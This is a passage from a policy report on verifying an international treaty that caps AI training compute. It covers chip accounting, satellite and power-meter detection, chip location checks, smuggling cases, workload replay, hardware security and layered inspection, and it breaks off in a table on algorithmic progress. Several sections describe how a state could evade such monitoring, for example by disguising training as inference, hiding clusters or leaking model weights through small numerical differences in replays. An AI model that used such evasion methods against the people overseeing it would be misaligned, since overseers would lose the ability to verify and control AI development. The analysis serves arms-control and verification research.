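A treaty body would start by asking each government to declare how many AI chips are in its territory, of which types and at which addresses, much as members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty report their nuclear material. This requires no new technology, only a domestic law that makes chip owners report to their government, so it could begin as soon as a treaty took effect. Secrecy need not prevent this. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. But a declaration covers only the chips a state admits to having, and Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding some.

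The sellers' records provide a first check, because very few companies can make the parts of an advanced AI chip. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce the high-bandwidth memory, and ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. If TSMC and its customers shared their order records, the treaty body could add up every chip made and compare the total with what states had declared. The memory makers' records would give a second total, because a company that under-reported its chips would have to explain where the memory went.

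These records work best for chips that have not been made yet. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored building. Koopmanschap and Barten, who work for the Existential Risk Observatory, think this would be technically sufficient today, since nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips and governments could halt production if tracking failed. They do not address whether companies or courts would accept it.

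Records of chips already sold get worse with every resale. Researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that collects data on AI, used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They attribute 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China and the rest to smaller companies or unknown owners. Knowing who owns a chip is also not enough to locate it. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres, which does not aim to be complete, covers buildings that hold only 15% of the chips.

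Customs data and bank reports could fill some of the gaps, and governments can collect both without the suspected state's permission. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) warn in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that buyers can get around them by using shell companies, older chips or domestically made chips. Counting chips from export licences can also overstate a country's stock, because approved chips may not have shipped. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by May 2026 the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped.

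### Counting and sealing

The next step is on-site inspection. In the simplest scheme in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), inspectors visit each declared data centre, count the chips and install security cameras to make sure none leave. Governments could do this now if they admitted foreign inspectors. Nuclear inspectors already use most of the techniques. They measure what is on site, put unique identifiers on items, check that a building matches its declared layout, and use seals and cameras to show whether anyone has moved anything between visits. For chips, inspectors could match the identifiers against the manufacturer's sales records, so that a missing serial number would point to a particular buyer.

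Baker estimates that inspections of large AI data centres would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards, or less. The estimate would not apply to a treaty that registers clusters of 16 chips. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres worldwide draw more than 0.1 megawatts, roughly the power needed for 100 H100s, according to figures that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. Many contain no AI chips, but someone would have to check. The monitored facilities in MIRI's draft would leave fewer sites to visit.

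A physical count is the most reliable evidence that declared chips exist and have not been moved. Inspectors can count chips in a building the state left off its list only if they have a reason to ask for access and the power to insist on it.

### Looking for undeclared sites

Satellites are good at finding large data centres because computers give off heat, and they can be used without anyone's consent. Outsiders can also estimate a site's computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) uses regulatory filings, data on chips and satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that Google's site in Nebraska has 237 megawatts of power for computing and the capacity of 199,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that counts chips of all types by their performance relative to an H100. The site could perform $10^{24}$ FLOP in under four hours. Very large sites also take long enough to build that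 there is plenty of time to photograph them. Those that Epoch AI follows in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* needed between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt.

The evidence decreases quickly as sites get smaller. The table combines the chip-days calculation with the physical signs that Koopmanschap and Barten describe for sites whose operators make no special effort to hide them.

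| Undeclared H100-equivalents | Time to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP | Continuous power | What shows from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | about 100 MW | A large industrial site, difficult to conceal |
| 10,000 | 3 days | about 10 MW | Cooling towers or chillers far too big for the building |
| 1,000 | 29 days | about 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | 9.5 months | about 100 kW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
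| 16 | 5 years | about 16 kW | Practically nothing |

One test gives some support for the 10-megawatt line. A program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Four misses are little evidence on which to base a treaty, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better than open research. But the misses make sense, because cooling-tower arrays are only economic above roughly 5 to 10 megawatts, and below that a data centre uses the same machinery as thousands of other buildings.

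Comparing the table with the registration limits shows that the usefulness of satellites depends on the level of the cap. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, around the smallest that satellites reliably find, could perform about $1.3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP in a year. Satellites could therefore help a great deal in enforcing a cap of $10^{27}$, but very little in enforcing a cap of $10^{24}$, which a thousand chips in an unremarkable building would exceed within a month. Newer chips make detection harder because they fit more computing into each megawatt. Epoch AI projects that by late 2028 the Omaha site will hold 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 megawatts. At that density, a site just under the 10-megawatt line would contain about 23,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 8,000 at the Omaha site's present density.

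Electricity records offer a second way to search for data centres, which draw a high and nearly constant load. But even a 10-megawatt data centre has a load like that of a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine, and a 100-kilowatt one is hard to distinguish from millions of ordinary commercial customers. Utilities would also have to hand over their data, and a state could bypass them by generating power on site. Thermal satellite images may help show whether a suspicious building is in use. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims that they reveal when a data centre starts running, but SatVu sells the images and so has a commercial interest in the claim.

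All of this becomes less reliable if a government is trying to hide its chips. It could put them underground and pump the heat into a lake or the sea, as Wasil and colleagues describe. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that with active concealment, inspectors could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats satellite images as a supplement and relies more on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence services. These could start with little preparation. The US securities regulator, for instance, already pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from their reports. But a secret cluster of 1,000 chips needs few staff, and if the government chooses them for loyalty, there may never be a whistleblower.

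### Chips that report their own location

Inspectors would have less searching to do if they could verify chips' locations remotely. The most common proposal is to time a chip's reply to a message. A trusted server at a known address sends a challenge to the chip, which signs its reply with a secret key stored in its hardware. Since no signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres per millisecond, a reply within one millisecond proves that the chip is less than 150 kilometres away. A chip moved from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres, would take at least about 17 milliseconds to answer a Malaysian server. A slow reply does not prove that a chip has moved, because congested networks also cause delays.

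The basic method works on existing hardware. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* (2025) reports a successful demonstration with H100s. The main weakness is that if a state extracts the key from a chip, any computer near the server can answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart expect that attestation would need better protection against tampering before it could withstand a government. The method also depends on the cooperation of owners, who can refuse to update a chip's software or disconnect it. A treaty would need to require inspectors to visit whenever a chip stops answering, and they would then spend much of their time on broken chips.

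The United States may soon adopt location checks on advanced AI chips for its own purposes. The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to introduce them. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last committee chair whose consent was needed agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill. Congress has yet to pass that bill. According to Lau and colleagues, Nvidia has separately announced that some overseas cloud companies must verify where its chips are.

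This would give engineers useful experience, but a treaty is a harder problem than export control because inspectors need to know which building a chip is in, not just which country. China would also have to trust hardware designed by its rival, and Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of on-chip methods. In the first years of a treaty, attestation is more likely to reduce the number of inspections than to replace them.

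### Chips that have already escaped control

American export controls are the closest thing to a trial of chip accounting, and chips have been getting past them for years, although Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion. Transformer cites a *Financial Times* investigation that found Nvidia chips worth $1 billion reaching China in three months. At about $31,000 per H100, the price implied by MIRI's estimate for 16 of them, $1 billion would buy about 32,000 chips, enough to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in less than a day. The real number could be lower because smugglers charge a premium. Erich Grunewald, a researcher on computing policy, told Transformer that a shell company in Malaysia or another country typically imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

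Prosecutors have described similar schemes. In November 2025 the US Justice Department indicted three Chinese nationals for allegedly smuggling chips through Thailand and Malaysia, and in March 2026 it charged three people with conspiring to smuggle AI chips worth billions of dollars to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The charges and the sums are prosecutors' claims, but they suggest that the *Financial Times* figure is plausible.

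The largest suspected case is Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company that began as an offshoot of a Chinese games business. According to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* (2026), Bloomberg's review of trade records found that the company had bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware and rented much of it to the Chinese company Alibaba. US officials suspect that it also helped to smuggle chips into China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has not been charged. Renting out chips in Malaysia differs from smuggling them because a treaty body could still count the rented chips where they are, even if it had to ask who was using them.

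The case shows how slow investigations can be. The US inquiry began in 2024. Commerce officials asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed a month later, according to Raj, in *Explained* (2026). The Commerce Department did not put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist until 23 November 2026, when it cited a risk of diversion. More than two years after investigators began looking at one company in a friendly country, with the manufacturer's records available to them, the public still does not know whether chips are missing. A violator with a thousand chips needs 29 days, so a treaty body would have to be much faster. It would have some advantages over the Commerce Department, above all that China would owe it cooperation.

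Chips made in China are a separate problem because they never appear in TSMC's books. Huawei designs a line of AI chips called Ascend, and the memory maker CXMT aims for 30% of the world market by 2030 in DRAM, the memory used to build high-bandwidth memory, according to Tom's Hardware. As this industry grows, foreign sales records will cover a shrinking share of China's chips, and only inspectors inside Chinese factories could count the rest. For now, equipment makers' records give outsiders some idea of Chinese capacity. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. The defence bill that would require location checks would also restrict these equipment sales, which may slow China's production but would leave foreigners with less information about the production that continues.

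### Reconstructing the stock

Even perfect tracking of new chips would leave the millions that companies bought before anyone kept treaty accounts. The treaty body would have to work out this baseline as

$$\text{missing} = \text{made} - \text{found at declared sites} - \text{provably destroyed}.$$

Koopmanschap and Barten think that further tracing would leave on the order of a million chips without a known owner. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, in reply to people who think the missing chips hardly matter because new production will soon far exceed the old stock. The arithmetic supports Scher and colleagues, at least for a cap as low as theirs. If an inventory of 20.2 million chips missed only one in 10,000, about 2,000 chips would be unmonitored, and together they could reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in two weeks.

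Some of the missing chips will be in China in violation of American law. A Chinese company that declared them would be admitting to a breach of export controls and might expose its suppliers to prosecution. To get honest declarations, a treaty would probably have to include an amnesty for chips declared by a certain date. It would be hard to persuade Congress to accept this, because it is now tightening the controls.

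The International Atomic Energy Agency has dealt with a similar problem in accounting for nuclear material. It plans its inspections around the amount needed for one bomb, which it sets at 8 kilograms for plutonium. The equivalent for a cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP is 79 chips, the number that could exceed the cap in a year. Chips are easier to count than plutonium because each one is a separate object with a serial number. Plutonium passes through a plant as liquid and powder, so every measurement of it has some error.

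In other ways, chips are harder to find and count than nuclear material. States and their contractors have made and held most of the world's plutonium, whereas thousands of private buyers acquired AI chips on an open market. Nuclear work also leaves traces, while a chip switched off in a locked room leaves nothing comparable. In 1992, for example, inspectors concluded from samples that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared.

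Baker found that the older nuclear safeguards system, in which inspectors concentrated on what states declared, repeatedly missed undeclared facilities. Iraq came close to a bomb despite inspections. Governments then gave inspectors wider access through agreements known as Additional Protocols. Baker knows of no major failure under that stronger system, although few states are known to have tested it. He argues that an AI treaty could likewise begin with a limited inspection system whose powers governments can extend quickly. But governments strengthened nuclear inspections only after a near-disaster, and doing the same under an AI treaty might be too late if the first hidden cluster had already produced the forbidden model.

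One part of the baseline problem, the uncertainty about old sales, would matter less over time if the treaty body controlled all new production. Plutonium remains usable for thousands of years, but AI chips wear out, and their owners usually replace them within several years. A hidden stock of chips would therefore shrink each year, although better algorithms could offset this by letting the surviving chips do more.

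## Checking what the chips are used for

An operator can break the treaty with chips that inspectors have already found, counted and sealed into a building, because the same chips can train a forbidden model or do permitted work such as answering a chatbot's users. Unlike work with uranium, computation leaves no physical trace that inspectors can sample afterwards, and the operator can move the finished model elsewhere. Inspectors therefore have to monitor the chips while they are running or keep records that the operator cannot alter.

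Inspectors also have to account for nearly all of the chips' time. A site with 100,000 H100s running at 40% of peak performs about $1.3 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP a year, more than a thousand times MIRI's proposed ceiling of $10^{24}$. The operator could exceed the ceiling by diverting less than 0.1% of the site's work. If monitoring left 1% of the work unexplained, the operator could carry out a dozen forbidden training runs a year.

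Even after inspectors have located every data centre, they have to check three things about each: that the declared work took place, that it followed the rules, and that the chips did nothing else. Baker and colleagues, who set out these three checks, point out that a rational cheat would target the one that is easiest to defeat, so the weakest check determines how good the whole system is.

### Telling training from inference

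During inference, data passes through the model in one direction to produce an answer. During training, the chip also works backwards through the model to calculate how each weight contributed to the error, and then updates the weights. The update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the chip's power draw dips briefly. When thousands of chips train one model together, they also alternate between calculating and exchanging results, about once a second, which makes the whole building's power draw rise and fall.

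In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested whether an outsider can recognise these patterns. They clamped a current sensor around the supply cables of a single Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100, and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not learned from. They then disguised training as inference in four ways, and tested the software on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It detected at least 99% of recordings for three of the disguises and between 48% and 88% for the hardest. Adding a rule that checks for the power dip during the update raised detection of the hardest to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%. But Gargiulo and Kulp tried only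 four, and a government would have years to look for better ones.

Another approach is to record only the permitted work and flag anything that differs from it, which avoids having to guess how someone might cheat. Kimpson (2026) tested this on one H200 GPU in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. The monitor caught all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among ordinary inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

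This method depends on the recording of permitted work. If the recording leaves out some of the operator's legitimate work, the alarm sounds almost constantly and inspectors notice the mistake. But an operator who gets training into the recording can cause the monitor to miss hidden training without raising any alarm. Inspectors would therefore need firm control of the chips while they make the recording. Kimpson did not test an operator who adapts the disguise to the detector.

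Both experiments used one chip, and Kimpson's model had only 168 million weights, a tiny fraction of a frontier model's size. At one false alarm per 8.8 hours per chip, a site with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could choose to respond only when many alarms go off together, since a large training run uses many chips, but neither experiment shows how well that would work.

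A single meter on a building's power supply would be much cheaper than a sensor on every chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), such a meter, taking only two readings a second, detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false alarm rate of 1%. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a full day the meter detected at least 87% of the disguised runs. Small training experiments suggested that this disguise would require 93% to 267% more compute for the same result, so a cheat with a fixed number of chips would need roughly two to four times as long. That would give inspectors more time to find other evidence.

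These figures come from simulated power data, and the meter detects a regular rhythm that other kinds of work can also produce. Detection was also easier in the simulation than it would be under a low cap, because the main training run took up 90% of the site's peak AI power. At a site with 100,000 chips, a violator could reach $10^{24}$ FLOP within a month using 1% of them, and the rhythm of such a small run would be much fainter.

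### Measuring how much work the chips did

Inspectors could also use power readings to estimate the total amount of computation and compare it with what the operator declared. The power draw at any moment is

$$P = rF + P_0,$$

where $F$ is the number of operations per second, $r$ is the energy per operation and $P_0$ is the power that goes to everything else, such as cooling. If $r$ were constant, inspectors could calculate $F$ directly. In practice $r$ varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. The same reading is therefore compatible with a little expensive computation or a lot of cheap computation. The most work an operator could hide is roughly

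$$\frac{\text{highest energy use that honest work could explain} - \text{energy that the declared work really needs}}{\text{lowest possible energy per hidden operation}}.$$

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied how much hidden work a power meter could miss on Nvidia's older A100 chips. In the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. Real schedules may not reach this upper bound, but one designed to fool the meter hid at least 41%. When inspectors could repeat the declared work under known conditions and the operator faced other restrictions, the upper bound fell to 5.9%.

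That is a large improvement, but enforcing a low cap requires much more precision. If the same 5.9% applied to 100,000 H100s, the hidden work could reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in about two days. Reaching $10^{27}$ FLOP would take more than five years, so power meters could help to enforce a cap at that level. For a cap as low as MIRI's, they could only support other methods.

### Limiting the links between chips

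Inspectors could make training impractical instead of watching for it. Chips that train a model together have to exchange enormous sets of weight adjustments, whereas chips that serve a chatbot send out only text. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and only a slow connection to the outside.

Suppose 128 chips each produce 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. At about four bytes per token, the group needs to send out about one megabyte per second. A full set of adjustments for a model with 70 billion weights is 140 gigabytes, at two bytes per weight. Sending it at one megabyte per second would take 39 hours, while ordinary training needs an exchange about once a second.

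Inspectors could enforce this limit without seeing any code, by examining the cabling and making sure nobody changed it. Scher and Thiergart think minor modifications to existing technology would be enough for this. The limit does not stop training inside a group, and a group of 128 H100s could reach $10^{24}$ FLOP by itself in seven and a half months. Smaller groups would take longer but would also serve large models less efficiently. New training methods that need fewer exchanges between chips would weaken the limit further.

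### Recording work and running it again

To check the details of a declared job, inspectors can repeat parts of it. The procedure would go roughly like this:

1. The operator saves the code, the data and regular snapshots of the weights for each job.
2. At the time of the job, inspectors receive a hash of each record. A hash is a short code computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, but nobody can reconstruct the file from it, so the operator cannot rewrite the record later and inspectors learn nothing from the hash alone.
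3. Inspectors later choose some records at random, and the operator has to produce files that match their hashes.
4. Trusted computers start from one snapshot, repeat a short piece of the job and check whether they arrive at the next snapshot.
5. Inspectors add up the chip time of all declared jobs and compare it with the time for which the chips were available.

A fairly small sample is enough. If a share $p$ of the records is false, the chance that $k$ random checks find at least one false record is

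$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how random checks could find false records. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding a false one, however large the data centre is. But these checks can't find a secret training run, because it has no record, so inspectors also need a way to discover missing records.

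Cankaya and colleagues propose checking what the chips are used for by monitoring the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. A gateway device would hash all the data that enters or leaves, and the operator would later have to show that the declared jobs account for it. The device would also even out the timing of messages and overwrite their unused parts, since an operator could hide information in either. Splitters in the optical fibre would give each side its own copy of the signal, so neither would have to trust a processor that the other had supplied. A secret training run could still take place inside the building, but the operator would struggle to get the results out.

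The design relies on the gateway being the only way out, so other inspectors would have to watch the building to ensure this. Nobody has yet tested the full device in hardware, although Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

Exact replay has a technical obstacle, because the same job can give slightly different results each time. Computers round numbers as they go, so adding them in a different order can change the total. The order depends on the type of chip and on how many requests it handles at once. If inspectors accept small differences, the operator can hide messages in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token would remain available for this. A data centre with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, could then leak

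$$200{,}000 \times 2{,}000 \times 0.1 = 4 \times 10^7\ \text{bits per second},$$

which is enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

This problem now looks easier to solve than it did in 2025. According to Cankaya and colleagues, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released software with its V4 model in April 2026 that produces identical results every time, supposedly with little loss of speed. If operators had to use such software and log how they grouped requests, inspectors could require their own results to match the operator's exactly. But they would need the same type of chip as the operator, or software that imitates it exactly.

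### Security features in the chip and around it

A chip could also keep the records itself. Many processors already have a feature called secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could make the chip sign a certificate for each job, stating which code and data produced which model. In a stricter version, a chip would stop working unless it regularly received a new licence. On-chip records would be much more precise than readings from outside sensors, because the chip handles the code and data directly, while sensors can only infer what it is doing.

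Existing chips are not secure enough to verify what they are used for. Baker and colleagues note that a graduate student broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's relevant technologies. Under a treaty, the chips would have to withstand attacks by intelligence agencies, which have far more money than a graduate student and may be able to give orders to the manufacturer. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after production, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

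The designer or the factory could also deliberately build in a flaw that ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal, such as a hidden circuit that lets someone forge certificates. Inspectors could take a random sample of chips apart layer by layer and compare the circuits with the official design. But the manufacturer would have to disclose that design, and checking it is still an open research problem. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and others, which found no single technique that gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. American inspectors would therefore have as much reason to doubt certificates from Huawei's chips as China would have to doubt those from Nvidia's.

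Separate devices next to the chips avoid part of this difficulty, because engineers can design them for security alone. One proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), would place a secure processor beside each AI chip, inside an enclosure that could destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it connects to. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. In mid-2026, Cankaya and colleagues still listed tamper-proof enclosures among the proposed solutions. Limited funding may be one reason for the slow progress. Baker and colleagues counted $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024, roughly the price of 130 H100s.

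A device that can switch off a rival's chips can also be used as a weapon. A government might fear that the other side would disable its data centres during a crisis, even without a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. This would reduce the danger of abuse but would also let a violator's allies delay enforcement.

### Protecting secrets from the inspectors

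An inspector with enough access to check a training run could also steal the code, the training data or the weights, and inspecting a military computing job could reveal what a government is planning. Even sensors outside the chip can leak information. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research in which attackers used physical signals to recover a model's structure and weights. Operators may therefore be least willing to accept the fast sensors that give inspectors the clearest evidence, while a slow meter on the building reveals less to spies but also less to inspectors.

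Cryptography offers a partial answer. A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data, for example that a certain output came from the model whose hash the inspectors hold. Kimpson and colleagues note in their study of covert compute that a "hollow" model can pass some proofs of inference with little computation, and that proofs of training need the operator's cooperation. Such proofs also cover only the declared work, so an operator can truthfully prove that one job took place while running an undeclared job on other chips.

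The other answer is a facility that both sides control. In the version Baker and colleagues describe, the inspectors supply and run the computers in an inner room. The operator's side controls the outer room, where it blocks radio signals, searches people as they leave and limits what information leaves. The operator can then bring in its secrets, and the inspectors can repeat the declared work. If each check releases only a pass or a fail, 3,200 checks reveal 400 bytes. A large model can take up a terabyte, more than two billion times as much.

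Such a facility is harder to run when a result is ambiguous. An inspector following up on a suspicious detail needs to see more than a pass or a fail, and people cannot forget what they have seen. Baker and colleagues discuss isolating volunteer inspectors, or using AI agents whose memory can be erased afterwards, though it is unclear when such agents would be reliable enough. Choosing the computers is also difficult, because an exact replay requires the operator's type of chip, which the inspectors may not trust. One expert told Baker and colleagues that imitating an AI chip in software costs around 10,000 times as much as using the real one. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

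Confidential testing has been tried at least once, on a small scale. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute piloted AI safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. They used confidential computing, a hardware feature that lets several parties process their data together without showing it to one another. The pilot is evidence that cooperative organisations can run such tests, but it did not involve a rival government trying to break the security.

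Military data centres would probably be the hardest case. Few governments would run secret military work at a shared facility, but if the treaty exempted military sites, a government could train a forbidden model there. A compromise might be to limit the links between chips at these sites and meter their power, without replaying any jobs. Inspectors would learn less, so the parties would have to accept a greater risk of cheating at military sites, where the incentive to cheat is strongest.

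### Six layers of verification

Since every method has weaknesses, Baker and colleagues recommend using several at once. They define a layer as a set of similar methods that together cover everything inspectors have to check, including the search for undeclared chips, so that a complete layer could verify compliance without the others. They identify six "largely independent" layers:

| Layer | How it would reveal a violation | Readiness | Main gaps |
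|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records show forbidden work, or a locked chip refuses to run it | Commercial versions exist, but a state could probably break them | Secure designs that leading chipmakers adopt; ways to find hidden flaws; software that recognises disguised work |
| Network taps | The data that chips exchange does not fit the declared job | The gateway of Cankaya and colleagues is a design; the strongest taps need new hardware next to the chips | Proof from traffic that only the declared job ran; trusted facilities |
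| Analogue sensors and replay | Power or other readings do not fit the declared job, or a replay gives a different result | Tests on single chips; simulations of whole sites | Detection of faked records; better predictions of a job's power use; tamper-proof enclosures |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report a violation | Could start soon | Unknown effectiveness against a small and loyal team |
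| Interviews | Staff contradict each other or admit a violation | Could start soon | No reliable way to detect lies |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages or hacked computers provide evidence | Already in use | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

The methods that rely on people work better because AI projects are large. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. Those running a secret project would try to use far fewer people, and AI agents that write code could help them. Whether staff would dare to speak out depends on how well the treaty protects whistleblowers from their own government.

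Baker and colleagues intend the six layers to detect the use of thousands of chips for several months. Even at the bottom of that range, 2,000 H100s running for 60 days would perform about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, four times MIRI's limit. A government could therefore exceed MIRI's limit without reaching the scale this system is designed to detect. Baker and colleagues think that network taps and security features in chips might also work for some smaller-scale uses, but these two layers need the most new hardware.

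### How independent the layers are

Suppose that each of the six layers misses a given violation half of the time. If the layers are fully independent, the chance that all six miss it is

$$0.5^6 = \frac{1}{64} \approx 1.6\%.$$

Now suppose that in 10% of cases something defeats all six layers at once, and that they are independent otherwise. The chance of a miss becomes

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5^6 \approx 11.4\%,$$

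about seven times as high. A seventh layer of the same quality would lower it only to 10.7%, and no number of further layers could bring it below 10%. Reducing the shared failure from 10% to 5% of cases would lower it to 6.5%. Once a system has several layers, it is more useful to look for what they have in common than to add another.

The percentages are invented for illustration, because nobody has data on how often the layers would fail. But shared weaknesses are easy to find. Network taps and analogue sensors may depend on the same trusted facility to analyse their data, so a flaw in that facility's computers could defeat both. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and spies all depend on someone who knows about the violation and reveals it, willingly or not, so a government weakens all three by employing only a few loyal people. In the extreme case, the three technical layers would always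 succeed or fail together, and so would the three that rely on people. The chance that all six miss a violation would then be $0.5 \times 0.5 = 25\%$.

A hidden cluster of chips from before the treaty could come close to evading every layer of verification. The chips would have no special security features, taps or sensors. If the staff were few and loyal, only foreign intelligence services would have a reasonable chance of finding the site. Better monitoring of declared data centres would not help find a hidden one, and might make hiding one more attractive to a cheat.

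The layers can also strengthen each other, which the calculation leaves out. Defeating the sensors takes engineers to tamper with them, and each engineer is another possible informant. Baker and colleagues rely on this effect when they argue that many imperfect methods can add up to a strong system. Their argument is plausible for a violation at a large declared site, where many people would have to take part.

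### What inspectors could do today

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, four include monitoring devices outside the chips, and only three include re-running declared work. The methods proposed most often are roughly the ones available now. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that most technical methods needed years of research, but argued that physical access can often replace them. Inspectors living at a data centre could examine cables, watch who enters and check what staff tell them against the site's records.

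If inspectors still cannot tell what a group of chips is doing, the operator can turn the chips off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this as the reliable last resort, and MIRI's draft contains the same rule. A chip without power cannot train anything, and inspectors can use a meter and a camera to confirm that it has no power. A treaty that halts development could therefore start before the verification technology is ready. However, every chip that inspectors could not check would have to stay off, including those that run permitted services such as chatbots or medical software. Better verification would let governments turn more of them back on.

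This last resort is much less useful to a treaty that allows frontier training under supervision, such as the Existential Risk Observatory's audit treaty, because inspectors would have to know which model the chips were training, on what data and with what safeguards. That requires replay or secure records from the chips, and the security for both is unfinished.

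## Progress that chip monitoring would miss

AI could keep improving under a compute cap even if inspectors found every chip and knew what each one was doing. Developers could invent more efficient algorithms, run existing models for longer, link many small sites into one training run or retrain models whose weights are already public. AI systems could also do much of the research themselves. MIRI's draft therefore restricts research as well as training, but inspectors can't monitor research by counting chips.

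### How fast a fixed cap erodes

Suppose better methods multiply what each FLOP achieves by a factor $g$ every year. After $t$ years, a training run at a cap $C$ matches what $C \times g^t$ buys now. At the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues assume, three years would turn MIRI's ceiling into the equivalent of

$$10^{24} \times 3^3 = 2.7 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP},$$

which is more than the roughly $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP estimated for GPT-4. The resulting model would be better than GPT-4, because OpenAI trained GPT-4 with the methods of several years ago. If the yearly gain were sixfold, the equivalent would be

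$$10^{24} \times 6^3 \approx 2.2 \times 10^{26}\ \text{FLOP},$$

or about eleven times GPT-4's training compute.

More efficient training methods help small clusters in the same way. Sixteen H100s, the most that MIRI's draft leaves unregistered, perform about $2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP in a year at 16-bit speeds. Matching GPT-4's training run on them within a year would require methods a hundred times as efficient as today's. If efficiency improves 3x a year, reaching that level would take a little over four years. At 6x a year, it would take about two and a half.

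The rate of this progress is poorly known. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the error bars of published estimates run from 1.1x to 300x a year, mainly because developers rarely disclose their training compute and benchmarks soon become too easy to track progress. The paper's best guess is 10x, with an 80% chance of a rate between 2x and 50x. One of its firmer examples is OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which does much better than GPT-3 on a test of general knowledge with about the same training compute.

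At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates algorithmic progress at about 1.6x a year if training data and model size stay fixed. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach each level of capability, and averages the trends using subjective weights.

| Gain per year | Basis | What $10^{24}$ FLOP matches after three years | Time until the cap matches GPT-4's compute |
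|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6x | Gundlach | $4 \times 10^{24}$ | 6.4 years |
| 3x | Assumption of Scher and colleagues | $2.7 \times 10^{25}$ | 2.7 years |
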